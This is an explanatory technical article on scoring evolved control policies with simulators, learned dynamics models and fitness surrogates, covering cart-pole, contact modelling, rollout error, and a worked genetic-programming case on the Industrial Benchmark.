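# Evaluating evolved control policies on a model of the system, and what model error does to the result

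## What it means to score a controller on a model

A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action, such as how hard to push a cart or how far to open a valve. The rule can be an equation, a short program or a small neural network. An evolutionary search for such a rule generates many candidates, scores each one and builds the next batch from those that scored best. The search can go through a million candidates, far more than engineers could test on most real machines, so they usually compute the scores on a system model, which is anything that stands in for the real system. It can be a hand-written simulator or a learned dynamics model, which is a function fitted to recorded data. No model is exactly right, so some of the scores are wrong, but the search still uses them to pick its winner.

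### A pole on a cart

A common teaching example of a control task is balancing a pole hinged to a cart, which the controller pushes left or right along a straight track. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) used a version of this task in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*.

The *state* $s$ consists of four numbers: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. The *action* $a$ is a force between −10 and +10 newtons, which the policy $\pi$ chooses every 0.025 seconds. The *transition function* $g$ gives the next state from the current state and action alone, $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$; here $g$ is ordinary mechanics. Each transition yields a *reward* $r$. The reward is 0 while the pole is within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of upright and the cart is within 0.5 length units of the middle of the track. It is −1 if the pole leans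 past 0.7 radians or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the middle, and −0.1 anywhere in between. Once a run has failed, the reward is −1 at every remaining step.

One simulated run of a policy from a start state is a *rollout*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R(s_0,\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1}),\qquad a_k=\pi(s_k),\quad s_{k+1}=g(s_k,a_k)$$

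Here $T$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards are added up, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. For the cart and pole, Hein and colleagues set $T = 100$, which is 2.5 seconds of balancing, and $\gamma = 0.97$, which gives the last reward about a twentieth of the weight of the first. They discount later rewards because uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks.

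### How genetic programming searches

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs or equations. *TinyverseGP* (Kalkreuth, Olivetti de França and colleagues, 2025) credits Cramer with introducing it and Koza with making it popular. Genetic programming usually stores each candidate as a tree. In the tree for $a = 10\theta + 2\dot\theta$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity, the plus sign is the root, the two multiplication signs are its children, and the constants and variables are the leaves. To get an action, the computer fills in the current state at the leaves and works up to the root.

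For the cart and pole, the search that Hein and colleagues ran goes like this:

1. Fill a population with 1,000 random trees, none deeper than five levels.
2. Score every tree.
3. Choose parents by *tournament selection*: draw three trees at random and take the one with the best score.
4. Apply *crossover* to pairs of tournament winners. Cut each tree at a compatible point and swap the subtrees below the cuts. Crossover supplies 45 percent of the next generation, and unchanged copies of tournament winners another 5 percent.
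5. Apply *mutation* to the best trees. Copy a tree several times, nudge its constants at random by something like a tenth of their size, and keep the best copy if it outscores the original. This supplies 10 percent.
6. Tidy up some trees by working out sums of constants and the like (10 percent), and fill the remaining 30 percent with new random trees.
7. Go back to scoring, and stop after 1,000 generations.

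Suppose crossover swaps $2\dot\theta$ in the equation above with the expression inside $\tanh(\theta + \dot\rho)$, where $\dot\rho$ is the velocity of the cart. The children are $10\theta + (\theta + \dot\rho)$ and $\tanh(2\dot\theta)$. Both may be poor controllers, in which case they will score badly. Many systems also mutate equations more drastically than this one, by replacing a whole subtree with a random one. The recipe includes a large share of newcomers because Hein and colleagues found that, with smaller populations and more generations, the search very often settled too early on mediocre equations.

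Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so a tree that wins by a small margin becomes a parent just as surely as one that wins by a large margin. This matters once the scores contain errors.

Without some limit the trees tend to grow, and long equations are hard to read. Hein and colleagues cap the *complexity* of a tree at 100, counting nodes by weight: 1 for a variable, a constant, or a plus, minus or multiplication sign; 2 for division; 4 for a logical "and" or "or", an absolute value or a hyperbolic tangent; 5 for an "if". The equation $10\theta + 2\dot\theta$ has a complexity of 7. The engineers who will receive the policy can set the weights according to what they find readable. The search ends with a list of the best policy found at each level of complexity. *Kozax*, a software library that de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2025) describe, keeps a policy on the final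 list only if it outscores all the simpler ones, which makes the list a *Pareto front*. Somebody then reads the list and decides how much extra length a better score is worth.

Policies of this sort are competitive on small problems. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher et al., 2026) cites a comparison on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Genetic programming matched or beat deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, on tasks with up to three actions to set at once, but fell behind on tasks with more. Newer methods also use large language models to produce candidate programs, and *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) lists search guided by these models as one of the current approaches. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted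 Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), for instance, a language model replaces crossover and mutation by writing new Python programs from old ones. The method still scores each program by running it in a simulation of a moon lander or a racing car, so its scores have the same problems as any others from a simulator.

### True fitness, model fitness and the gap between them

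A policy that balances the pole from one starting position may drop it from another. The score that drives the search, the *fitness*, is therefore an average of returns over a set $S$ of start states:

$$F(\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_s\,R(s,\pi)$$

The weights $w_s$ make likelier start states count for more. If every weight is 1, the formula is a plain average. $F(\pi)$ is the policy's *true fitness* when the transitions inside $R$ come from the real system $g$. Replacing $g$ with a model $\tilde g$, and changing nothing else, gives the *model fitness* $\tilde F(\pi)$.

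The model replaces the real system at every step of every rollout. It predicts a state, the policy chooses an action from that predicted state, and both go back into the model for the next prediction. After one wrong prediction, the simulated run and the real run can differ in their actions as well as their states. Hein and colleagues also allow for learning the reward function from data if nobody can write one down, in which case its errors affect the score too.

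The *fitness gap* of a policy is the difference between its two scores:

$$\Delta(\pi)=\tilde F(\pi)-F(\pi)$$

A policy with a model fitness of −4 and a true fitness of −11 has a gap of 7, meaning its score on the model is 7 too high. If the gap were the same for every policy, it would not harm the search, because tournaments depend only on the order of the scores. But if the gap varies, a policy can beat one with higher true fitness because its own gap is larger. When a search makes progress this way, it is called *model exploitation*.

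Nobody can measure the gap during the search, because that would require $F$, the quantity the model replaces. Measuring it for even one policy means running that policy on the real system. Benchmark studies avoid this problem by using a simulation as the "real" system. The "real" cart and pole of Hein and colleagues is software, and their neural network models imitate that software, so they could score any policy both ways without the risk that the owner of a gas turbine would face in testing policies on the machine.

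### Why the real system is rarely used

Most searches of any size need too many evaluations to close the gap by scoring policies on the real system instead of a model. A population of 1,000 over 1,000 generations requires a million evaluations. In the cart-pole settings above, each evaluation takes 1,000 rollouts, one per start state, and each rollout lasts 2.5 seconds. On a physical cart, that is about 42 minutes per policy and about 79 years for the whole search, not counting the time it takes to stand the pole up again between runs.

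The arithmetic is similar for robots. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), a study in which simulated robots evolved their bodies and each new body then learned to move, reports a total of 434,000 evaluations of 40 seconds each, which it calculates as 4,822 hours of robot time, or about 200 days without a break. Two runs in parallel took about 4.25 days on two 64-core processors.

Testing controllers on real robots has drawbacks besides the time it takes. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) list unreliable hardware, poor batteries, and the chance that a robot damages itself or injures a bystander. They say these dangers arise especially in the early stages of evolution, as one would expect when the first generation consists of random controllers. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) points out that someone also has to build,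 maintain and repair the robots. Real trials are also noisy. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) traces disturbances in the measurements to the robot's body, its surroundings and the interactions between them. Hein and colleagues write that for most industrial plants, the cost of running a potentially bad policy is prohibitive.

Evolution on hardware is still possible. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* reports effective optimisation from physical trials alone. But such work involves a trade-off, which *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) describes as one between search effectiveness and wear on the robot.

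A designer who uses a model because evolution needs too many trials for the real system often has to accept a rougher model for the same reason. A million evaluations require a fast simulator, and a fast simulator leaves out details of the real system. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), which evaluated its candidates only in simulation, calls low computational complexity essential because so many evaluations are needed.

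### Where the designer's intent can get lost

A designer gets from the intended task to the score that decides a tournament in three steps, each of which can leave out part of what the designer wants. The designer turns the task into a reward function, replaces the real system with a model, and replaces all the situations the model could simulate with a finite set of start states and rollouts.

Several reward functions are reasonable ways to express "keep the pole up" for a pole balanced on a cart, but they can rank the same two policies differently. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the version in the Gymnasium software library, gives +1 for every step until the pole passes 12 degrees, the cart leaves the track or the time is up. A cart that hovers two units off centre earns the full reward there, but loses 0.1 at every step under the reward of Hein and colleagues. Gymnasium is stricter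 about a pole that leans 20 degrees, ending the run where Hein and colleagues deduct 0.1. The Farama Foundation also offers a variant that gives 0 for every step and −1 for failure. Without a discount, a policy that drops the pole at once gets the same total under this variant as one that drops it just before time runs out. A discount restores the preference for failing late, and Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes pole balancing both as a task that ends upon failure and as a continuing task with a discounted return. If the reward ranks policies wrongly, a perfect model of the system will not correct the ranking.

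The finite sample also limits what a score can show. With a horizon of 2.5 seconds, a policy that would drop the pole after three seconds can score as well as one that would balance it for an hour. Gymnasium starts each state variable at a random value within 0.05 of zero, so a high score there is weak evidence that the policy can recover from a shove. Evolved controllers can also overfit the trials used to score them, so the simulated trials for the aquatic swarm were varied at random to prevent this.

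More computing helps with the sample. Write $\tilde F_S$ for the model fitness on the chosen start states, and $\tilde F_D$ and $F_D$ for the model fitness and true fitness over all the start states that the system will meet in use. Then

$$\tilde F_S(\pi)-F_D(\pi)=\big[\tilde F_S(\pi)-\tilde F_D(\pi)\big]+\big[\tilde F_D(\pi)-F_D(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error from having too few start states. It shrinks as the designer adds more of them, which takes little time on a fast model. The second bracket is the fitness gap over those same conditions of use. Extra rollouts don't change this gap, because they only make the estimate of the policy's score on the model more precise. Longer rollouts can widen it, since prediction errors build up over more steps.

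The subject here is the second bracket, the loss between the real system and the model. Reducing it takes information about the real system, which the designer can first use when choosing and building the model. Stating the task more carefully or running the same model on a bigger computer won't reduce this loss.

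## Choosing and building the model

A designer can use the real system's equations of motion to build a simulator by hand, or use recordings of the system at work to train a dynamics model. With a list of policies and the scores they earned, the designer can train a *fitness surrogate*, a function that predicts a policy's score without simulating what the policy does.

| | Hand-built simulator | Learned dynamics model | Fitness surrogate |
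|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to build | Engineering time; measured masses, lengths and friction | Recordings that cover the states and actions new policies will reach | Hundreds of policies with known scores |
| Cost of one score | A full rollout, slow if there is much contact | A full rollout, usually with cheap steps | A comparison with the stored policies |
| Where it goes wrong | Effects that nobody wrote down or that the program approximates | States and actions missing from the recordings | Policies unlike the stored ones |
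| When to choose it | The physics is well understood, or the machine does not exist yet | The machine is hard to describe in equations but already produces data | A good way of scoring policies exists but is slow |

### Hand-built simulators

A simulator used for evolution must be fast, start quickly and allow many copies to run side by side, according to Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), whose *20 Years of Reality Gap* draws on their group's work with wheeled, legged and humanoid robots. Speed matters because most experiments spend most of their time in simulation. A start-up time of two seconds adds 23 days over a million evaluations on a single processor. The need to run many copies side by side rules out programs with hidden global variables. The group found that Gazebo and V-Rep, two full-featured robot simulators, added too much overhead, so it wrote thin layers of code over bare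 physics libraries instead. For wheeled robots in mazes, it used a two-dimensional simulator that computes motion without forces.

Evolution also needs a simulator that stays stable under extreme inputs. Engineers tend to test controllers near sensible motions, but a random equation may drive a joint back and forth at full force. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis write that simulated robots commonly "explode", with their parts breaking away from the joints, because this makes the main body travel at high speed. Selection favors such robots if fitness is the distance covered.

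The weak points of physics simulators lie mostly in contact. Motion through free space is close to a solved problem: according to Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, a modern processor computes the accelerations of a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom in a few microseconds. The difficulty starts when a foot touches the ground. Let $\lambda_N$ be the push of the ground on the foot and $c_N$ the speed at which the foot leaves the ground. For a rigid foot on a rigid floor,

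$$\lambda_N\ge 0,\qquad c_N\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_N\,c_N=0$$

The ground can push on a foot but not pull it, and it stops pushing once the foot lifts off. Coulomb's law of friction limits the sideways force to $\mu\lambda_N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $\lambda_N$ is the normal force. A foot at rest on the floor can carry any load from zero upwards, so its position and speed don't determine the force on it. The simulator has to solve for all the contact forces together, which is hard in general.

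Many simulators therefore soften the rules. Some put a stiff spring and damper between foot and floor, which lets the foot sink slightly. Others make friction proportional to sliding speed, but then a foot that should stick will creep, because there is no friction until it moves. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) lists artefacts other researchers have observed in MuJoCo: objects can glide past each other without touching, and heavy softening can make slipping look like movement through syrup. Bullet, another widely used engine, keeps contact rigid, but its solver may stop after a fixed number of iterations and return an unfinished answer.

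Numerical integration also adds errors. Most robot simulators advance in fixed time steps, because predicting the exact moment of every collision is intractable in a complex scene. A foot that comes down at 2 metres per second moves a centimetre in a 5-millisecond step, so it can be almost a centimetre below the floor before the simulator registers the contact and a correction term pushes it back out. More sophisticated integration formulas help less here than in smooth motion, because the sudden changes at contact reduce their accuracy. Shorter steps help, but halving the step doubles the computing time of each simulation, and evolution may run a million of them.

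The contact model matters little for an arm moving through free air, but it affects every stride of a running robot. Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented several contact methods on one shared code base to limit other differences between them. They concluded that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap, the loss of performance when a controller moves from simulation to a robot. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three engines and report no notable gain in accuracy from any of them. They doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough for controllers to transfer to a robot without trouble. This is one group's experience from 2017, not a controlled comparison, but the trade-off they describe persists. Isaac Gym and Brax, for example, run large batches of simulations on graphics processors but use elementary contact models.

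### Learned dynamics models

A learned dynamics model needs recordings instead of equations. Each recording is a triple: a state, an action and the state that followed. The designer fits a function $f$ to predict the change from one state to the next,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=s_t+f(s_t,a_t)$$

and then uses it step by step in place of the real system.

The usual choice for $f$ is a neural network, which can handle many variables and large amounts of data. A *Gaussian process* predicts from the recorded transitions most similar to the current one and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. This makes it attractive when data are scarce, but the computation needed to fit a standard one grows with the cube of the number of recorded transitions. *Random Actions vs Random Policies* (Hanna, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) describes a shift in robotics from Gaussian processes to neural networks as problems arose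 with Gaussian processes.

A *regression tree* uses a series of thresholds to divide the states and actions into boxes, and predicts the average of the recordings in each box. Trees are quick to fit and can represent abrupt changes, such as a valve that sticks and then suddenly moves. But their predictions jump at the edge of each box and stay constant beyond the range of the data. If a pole never leaned more than 20 degrees in the data, the tree predicts the same motion at 40 degrees as at 20.

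These models all assume that the sensors show the whole state. If a camera reports only where the cart and pole are, two carts moving in opposite directions can look identical as they pass the same point. The designer can feed the model several past readings at once, or use a *recurrent network*, which carries a memory from step to step. Recurrent networks still drift when they run on their own predictions. *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (2019) tested for this by training a recurrent model on sequences of 10 steps and then having it predict 50.

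The type of model may matter less than one would expect. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) compared several types of network and training methods, and found that the system being modelled affected long-range error more than any of these choices.

### Where the recordings come from

A learned model is trustworthy only near the states and actions in its recordings, which depend on what was controlling the system at the time. If a competent operator kept the pole within three degrees of upright, the recordings contain no data on how it behaves at twenty degrees.

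Gaps in the actions are harder to spot. Suppose that near upright the pole obeys

$$\ddot\theta=12\,\theta-1.5\,a$$

so that it falls faster the more it leans, and a push in the direction of the lean slows the fall. (The numbers are invented, and the equation leaves out the cart's motion.) Suppose also that every recording comes from a cart running the policy $a=10\theta+2\dot\theta$. Putting the policy into the equation gives

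$$\ddot\theta=-3\,\theta-3\,\dot\theta$$

A model made of only this second equation, which has no action term, fits every recording perfectly. It also predicts that the pole rights itself whatever the cart does, so a policy that never pushes would get an excellent score. More recordings under the same controller would not expose the mistake, but a few random pushes would. Anyone who fits a model to the logs of a working plant faces this problem, because the plant's existing controller was usually running when those logs were recorded.

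A designer who can collect fresh data has two common ways to start. One is to apply random actions, holding each for a few steps. The other is to run random policies, for example small neural networks with random weights, which at least react to the state. Hanna and colleagues compared the two on a pair of simulated tasks. In one, a ball hangs on a string below a cup and the robot must swing it up and catch it. In the other, an arm with 20 joints reaches for points among walls. They trained the same kind of model on 5 to 20 episodes of each sort of data and had it predict whole trajectories from the archive of a novelty search, an evolutionary method that looks for new behaviours. These are the mean errors over a full episode (300 steps for the ball, 250 for the arm):

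| Episodes of data | Ball, random policies | Ball, random actions | Arm, random policies | Arm, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.14 | 26.56 | 16.34 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 3.98 | 7.11 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 15 | 2.88 | 4.40 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 4.46 | 5.47 | 0.92 | 1.05 |

Random policies did better on the ball, where they reached a wider range of positions. On the arm they did badly with five episodes, because they tend to push the joints at close to full force. The arm then hits a wall or itself, which ends the episode and leaves little data. Hanna and colleagues conclude that random actions are better for the arm, but their figures support this only at five episodes. From ten onwards, random policies do as well or slightly better. Some of the averages are also unreliable. The average of 26.56 has a standard deviation of 58, so a few very bad predictions probably account for most of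 it.

Splitting the episodes evenly between the two methods looks like a sensible default for an unfamiliar system. With five episodes, the mixture had an error of 7.1 on the ball and 1.1 on the arm, avoiding both of the very large errors in the top row.

Random behaviour of either kind seldom reaches the states where a good policy spends its time. A random controller rarely lands the ball in the cup, so the recordings contain little about what happens there. *Live in the Moment* (2022) shows the benefit of matching the data to the policy. A model adapted to the policy currently in training had much smaller errors for that policy than an ordinary learned model, both over one step and over many. Evolution makes such adaptation harder, because a population of 1,000 has no single current policy, and its members may visit quite different states. Designers can also collect new data from the real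 system as the search goes on.

### Error over one step and over a whole rollout

The usual way to test a learned model is to measure its *one-step error*, the error in predicting the next state, on recordings held out from training. A policy's score, however, depends on a whole rollout, in which the model takes its own earlier predictions as input.

A short calculation relates the two. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the simulated state and the real one after $t$ steps from the same start. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest one-step error that the model makes at states along the real run. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one simulated step, with the policy choosing the action, can stretch the distance between two states. Each step stretches the old error and adds a new one:

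$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and so}\qquad e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

for a rollout of $H$ steps and $L\neq1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of the same form. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the error can reach at most 0.01 if $L=0.9$, but 2.6 if $L=1.05$. The same model can thus be excellent or useless depending on whether small differences shrink or grow.

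The bound is a worst case, but experiments show the same difference between stable and unstable systems. Lambert and colleagues trained networks to predict simple linear systems whose stability they could adjust. The prediction error soon levelled off in clearly stable systems, grew rapidly in systems close to instability, and diverged too fast to plot in unstable ones. Many systems that people want to control, such as an upright pole, are unstable if left alone.

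Their experiments replayed recorded actions in the model. During evolution, the policy instead chooses each action from the predicted state, and this changes $L$. A policy that steadily brings the pole back to upright can shrink small errors, while one that reacts sharply to small changes can magnify them. Rollout error therefore varies between policies even if the model's one-step error is the same everywhere.

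Other methods can avoid long rollouts. Controllers that replan from each new measurement mostly look 20 to 30 steps ahead, according to Lambert and colleagues, and some reinforcement learning methods simulate only short stretches of behaviour. An evolutionary search that scores each policy on a complete run cannot avoid long rollouts unless the designer accepts a score that misses late failures.

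One-step error can also be low for trivial reasons. A pole turning at 0.2 radians per second moves 0.005 radians in a step of 0.025 seconds, so a model that always predicts "no change" in the angle is accurate to about a quarter of a degree. A lower one-step error doesn't guarantee a better rollout either. In Hanna and colleagues' ball task, going from 15 to 20 episodes of random policies lowered the one-step error slightly, from 0.018 to 0.017, but the error over 300 steps rose from 2.88 to 4.46. The rise may be due to chance, given the spread between runs.

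The larger problem is that the test recordings usually come from the same behaviour as the training recordings. The test error is then an average over states that the old controller visited, while evolution keeps producing policies that will visit others. In the pole example above, the model with no action in it would have zero error on every such test. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which better one-step accuracy did not always come with better control. A model can be accurate overall but fail in the small region that a task depends on, or be poor overall but good enough in that region. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), reports the same weak relationship between model accuracy and control across the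 field.

A more useful test is to set aside whole runs, preferably from policies unlike those that produced the training data. The designer starts the model where each run started, lets it predict to the end without correction, and compares the predicted return and path with the recorded ones. This still covers only policies that somebody has already run.

### Fitness surrogates

A fitness surrogate estimates a policy's fitness without a rollout. This is useful in genetic programming of scheduling rules, where scoring a rule is slow. In *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Rank-Based Phenotypic Characterisation for Dynamic Multi-Mode Project Scheduling*, Tian, Mei and Zhang (2026) evolve rules for projects with 200 activities. Whenever workers or machines come free, a rule decides which activity to start next and in which mode, such as quickly with many resources or slowly with few.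 A rule's fitness is the length of the project relative to a theoretical minimum, averaged over five simulated projects, so lower is better.

The surrogate rests on the assumption that rules which make similar decisions get similar scores. The method works as follows:

1. Before the search, record 20 decision situations from a simulation, each with more than ten options to choose from.
2. Apply every rule in the population to these situations and write down how it ranks the options. The ranks, strung together, form the rule's *behaviour vector*.
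3. Remove rules whose vectors are identical to another's, and score the rest in full simulations.
4. Breed more offspring than needed, say 2,000 for a population of 1,000. Compute their vectors and again remove duplicates.
5. For each new rule, find the scored rule with the nearest vector and copy its fitness as an estimate.
6. Keep the 1,000 offspring with the best estimates, score them in full simulations, and return to step 4.

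In an example with two situations and three options in each, rule A has the vector (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3) and a fitness of 1.70, and rule B has (3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2) and 1.82. A new rule has (1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3). Its distance, the sum of the absolute differences in rank, is 2 from A and 8 from B, so its estimated fitness is 1.70, the same as A's.

On one set of projects, with 2,000 offspring per generation, the estimates took 13 seconds, while the full simulations took 334 seconds. After a slow start, the search needed roughly 20 to 40 percent fewer full simulations to find rules as good as those from ordinary genetic programming. But the estimates are rough. When the surrogate was used to pick 1,000 rules out of 4,000, only 50 to 60 percent of the picks were among the true best 1,000. Random picking would give 25 percent.

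In this scheme such mistakes do little lasting harm, because every rule that passes the filter is fully simulated before it can become a parent. Tian, Mei and Zhang (2026), in *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Phenotypic Characterisation in Dynamic Multi-Mode Project Scheduling*, tested this by filtering with true scores instead of estimates, and the final rules were not significantly better. Much of the benefit in the study came from not simulating the same behaviour twice. Filtering by surrogate without removing duplicates brought no significant gain over ordinary genetic programming. Removing duplicates alone helped on two of the three sets of projects, and using both methods together did best on all three.

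The risk is greater if the estimate serves as the fitness. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this in *PGU-SGP*, where they evolve rules for dispatching trucks at a container port. They simulate one representative of each group of similar rules and estimate the scores of the rest, which cuts training time by about 76 percent. They point out that two rules can have identical behaviour vectors but different true scores, because a few dozen sampled decisions can't represent everything that happens in a port. When they compared the rules' contents as well as their decisions, the correlation between estimated and true fitness rose on all four data sets, in the best case from 0.75 to 0.85. As a safeguard, they allow only rules with simulated scores to pass unchanged into the next generation as elites.

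A nearest-neighbour surrogate fails when a rule is far from every stored sample, because it copies the nearest sample's score however distant that sample is. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Lifelong Learning of Scheduling Rules with Surrogate-assisted Genetic Programming*, where the search trains on four kinds of factory workshop in turn. While the search evolves rules for a new workshop, surrogates estimate how each rule would have done in the earlier ones, but rules that suit the new workshop may behave unlike any stored sample.

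Zhu and colleagues collected samples throughout each training run, where older methods used only the last generation, whose members tend to behave alike. They also set a distance limit, giving an infinitely bad score to any rule whose behaviour vector is more than 5 units (in straight-line distance) from its nearest sample. Each vector has 40 entries between 1 and 6, so a distance of 5 could mean 25 decisions that each differ by one rank, or a single decision that differs by five. In a check on three earlier workshops, the estimates were clearly more accurate inside the limit than outside it. With both changes, the final rules were on average 30 percent worse than rules trained on all the workshops at once, compared with 39 percent without either. The comparison removed both changes together, so it doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

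The limit also ranks an unfamiliar rule below a familiar bad one, because the unfamiliar rule gets an infinitely bad score. The filter will therefore discard a rule that does well by doing something new.

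## Evolving control equations on neural network models: a worked case

The cart-pole settings used so far come from a 2017 study in which Hein and colleagues applied the whole procedure to three tasks. For each task, they recorded data from the system, trained neural networks to imitate it, evolved equations on those networks, and ran the finished equations on the original system. They called the method *genetic programming for reinforcement learning*, or GPRL, and knew of no earlier work that had evolved policies on a model learned from recorded data. They also trained a neural network policy on each model to compare how both kinds of policy performed on the original system.

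### Data, networks and search settings

There are two tasks besides the cart and pole. In the first, the *mountain car*, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb the hill on the right, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gather momentum. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top and 0 from then on. The second task, the Industrial Benchmark, imitates the difficulties of running a turbine.

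Hein and colleagues recorded 10,000 transitions each for the car and the cart, using random actions. The cart's runs lasted 100 steps and started with the pole at any angle up to 0.7 radians and the cart anywhere on its track. The recordings therefore include steep pole angles that a competent operator would avoid. This makes the test easier than GPRL's intended use, which is learning from the logs of a plant run by its usual controller.

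Hein and colleagues trained one network for each state variable to predict its change over one step. The network for the pole's angle, for example, took in all four state variables and the action. Another network learned the reward from the state, the action and the next state. Each dynamics network had three hidden layers of ten neurons. They trained the networks on 80 percent of the data, used another 10 percent to choose which weights to keep, and evaluated the result on the last 10 percent. They write that training errors are excellent indicators of how well a model will work for finding policies. The experiments by Lambert and colleagues described above contradict this as a general rule, and here the 10 percent held out for evaluation came from the same random behaviour as the rest of the data.

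| | Mountain car | Cart and pole | Industrial Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Horizon (steps) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Discount factor | 0.985 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Population | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Start states per score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Complexity of the neural policy | 1,581 | 2,471 | 43,617 |

The last row gives the complexity of the neural policies when they are written out as equations. It uses the complexity count from the opening section, where evolved equations were capped at 100.

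### The Industrial Benchmark

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, describe a program that is meant to be as hard to control as a gas or wind turbine without simulating any particular one. The controller adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, which each run from 0 to 100. In one step it can move velocity by at most 1, gain by at most 10 and shift by at most 5.75. A *setpoint* $p$, comparable to the load that customers demand of a power plant, changes how the system responds, and the controller has no influence on it. Each step produces a consumption $c$ and a fatigue $f$, and the reward is

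$$r_{t+1}=-c_{t+1}-3f_{t+1}$$

Three processes with hidden variables determine these two numbers. One is an operating cost, which depends on the setpoint, the velocity $v$ and the gain $g$:

$$k_t=\exp\!\left(\frac{2p_t+4v_t+2.5g_t}{100}\right)$$

Raising the velocity by one point raises this cost by 4 percent. The increase reaches the controller late, because consumption contains a weighted average of the costs from five to nine steps earlier, with the most weight on the seventh. Random noise, which grows with consumption, also makes the increase harder to detect.

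The shift setting controls a second process, mis-calibration. The mis-calibration penalty depends on the shift and on a hidden position that moves over time. The best constant policy keeps the shift in a neutral zone, but a policy that swings the shift back and forth in a 24-step cycle does better.

The third process is fatigue, which rises when the controller lowers velocity and gain to save on operating cost. Two hidden variables also build up. If one of them reaches 1.2, it can start to grow by 10 percent a step, and fatigue jumps to a high level. A policy can appear to save on operating cost for dozens of steps before this happens.

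The full state has 20 numbers, of which the controller receives six: the three settings, the setpoint, consumption and fatigue. To make up for the missing ones, Hein and colleagues gave models and policies the last 30 readings of all six, 180 numbers in total. Later work such as *Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same 180-number state.

The models for this task come from Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*. They collected 100,000 transitions by applying random actions at ten different setpoints, then trained one recurrent network to predict consumption and another to predict fatigue. When the consumption network received past consumption as an input, its accuracy collapsed after a few steps of running on its own predictions. Without that input, its error stayed almost constant.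 But the fatigue network did better when it received past fatigue values. Only a test over many steps would have revealed this difference.

### Scores on the models

Hein and colleagues report *penalties*, which are fitness values with the sign reversed, so lower is better. On the mountain car model, the neural policy had a penalty of 41.0, and the median over ten GPRL runs was 41.8 for equations of complexity 5 or more. With this discount, those penalties correspond to reaching the top after about 63 and 65 steps, respectively. Even the simplest equation, $a=\dot\rho$, gets the car up the hill by pushing in whichever direction it is already moving.

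On the cart-pole model, the neural policy had a penalty of 27.1, and the median equation had a penalty of 27.5 or less from complexity 13 upwards. The ten runs agreed closely, choosing the same variables with similar ratios between their constants. The penalties are puzzlingly large, because with the stated reward and discount, a policy that keeps the pole from falling for all 100 steps can lose at most 3.2 points, and later publications with the same settings report penalties of about 2. The 2017 cart-pole figures are probably on another scale, so they are useful only for comparison with one another.

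On the Industrial Benchmark model, the neural policy had a penalty of 165.5, apparently an average per step. The median equation did worse, but one of the ten runs found a policy slightly better than the network's. This surprised Hein and colleagues, because a network with thousands of adjustable weights has far more freedom to fit the task.

### The order reverses on the true dynamics

The ranking changed when Hein and colleagues ran the policies on the original systems, using a new set of start states. On the cart and pole, the median equation of complexity 11 or more beat the neural policy. On the Industrial Benchmark, equations of complexity 11 or more also beat it. Hein and colleagues report no such reversal for the mountain car.

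Their explanation is that the neural policy had overfitted its model and exploited the inaccuracies, while the equations generalised better because their form was restricted. If so, part of the network's lead on the model came from model errors that favoured it. The next section covers how such reversals arise in general.

### Copying a neural policy

Hein and colleagues also tried to find short equations that imitate good neural policies, using *symbolic regression*, which is genetic programming used to fit data. They ran each neural policy on its model, recorded 70,000 to 100,000 pairs of state and action, and evolved equations to reproduce the actions. In every task the population was ten times as large as GPRL's.

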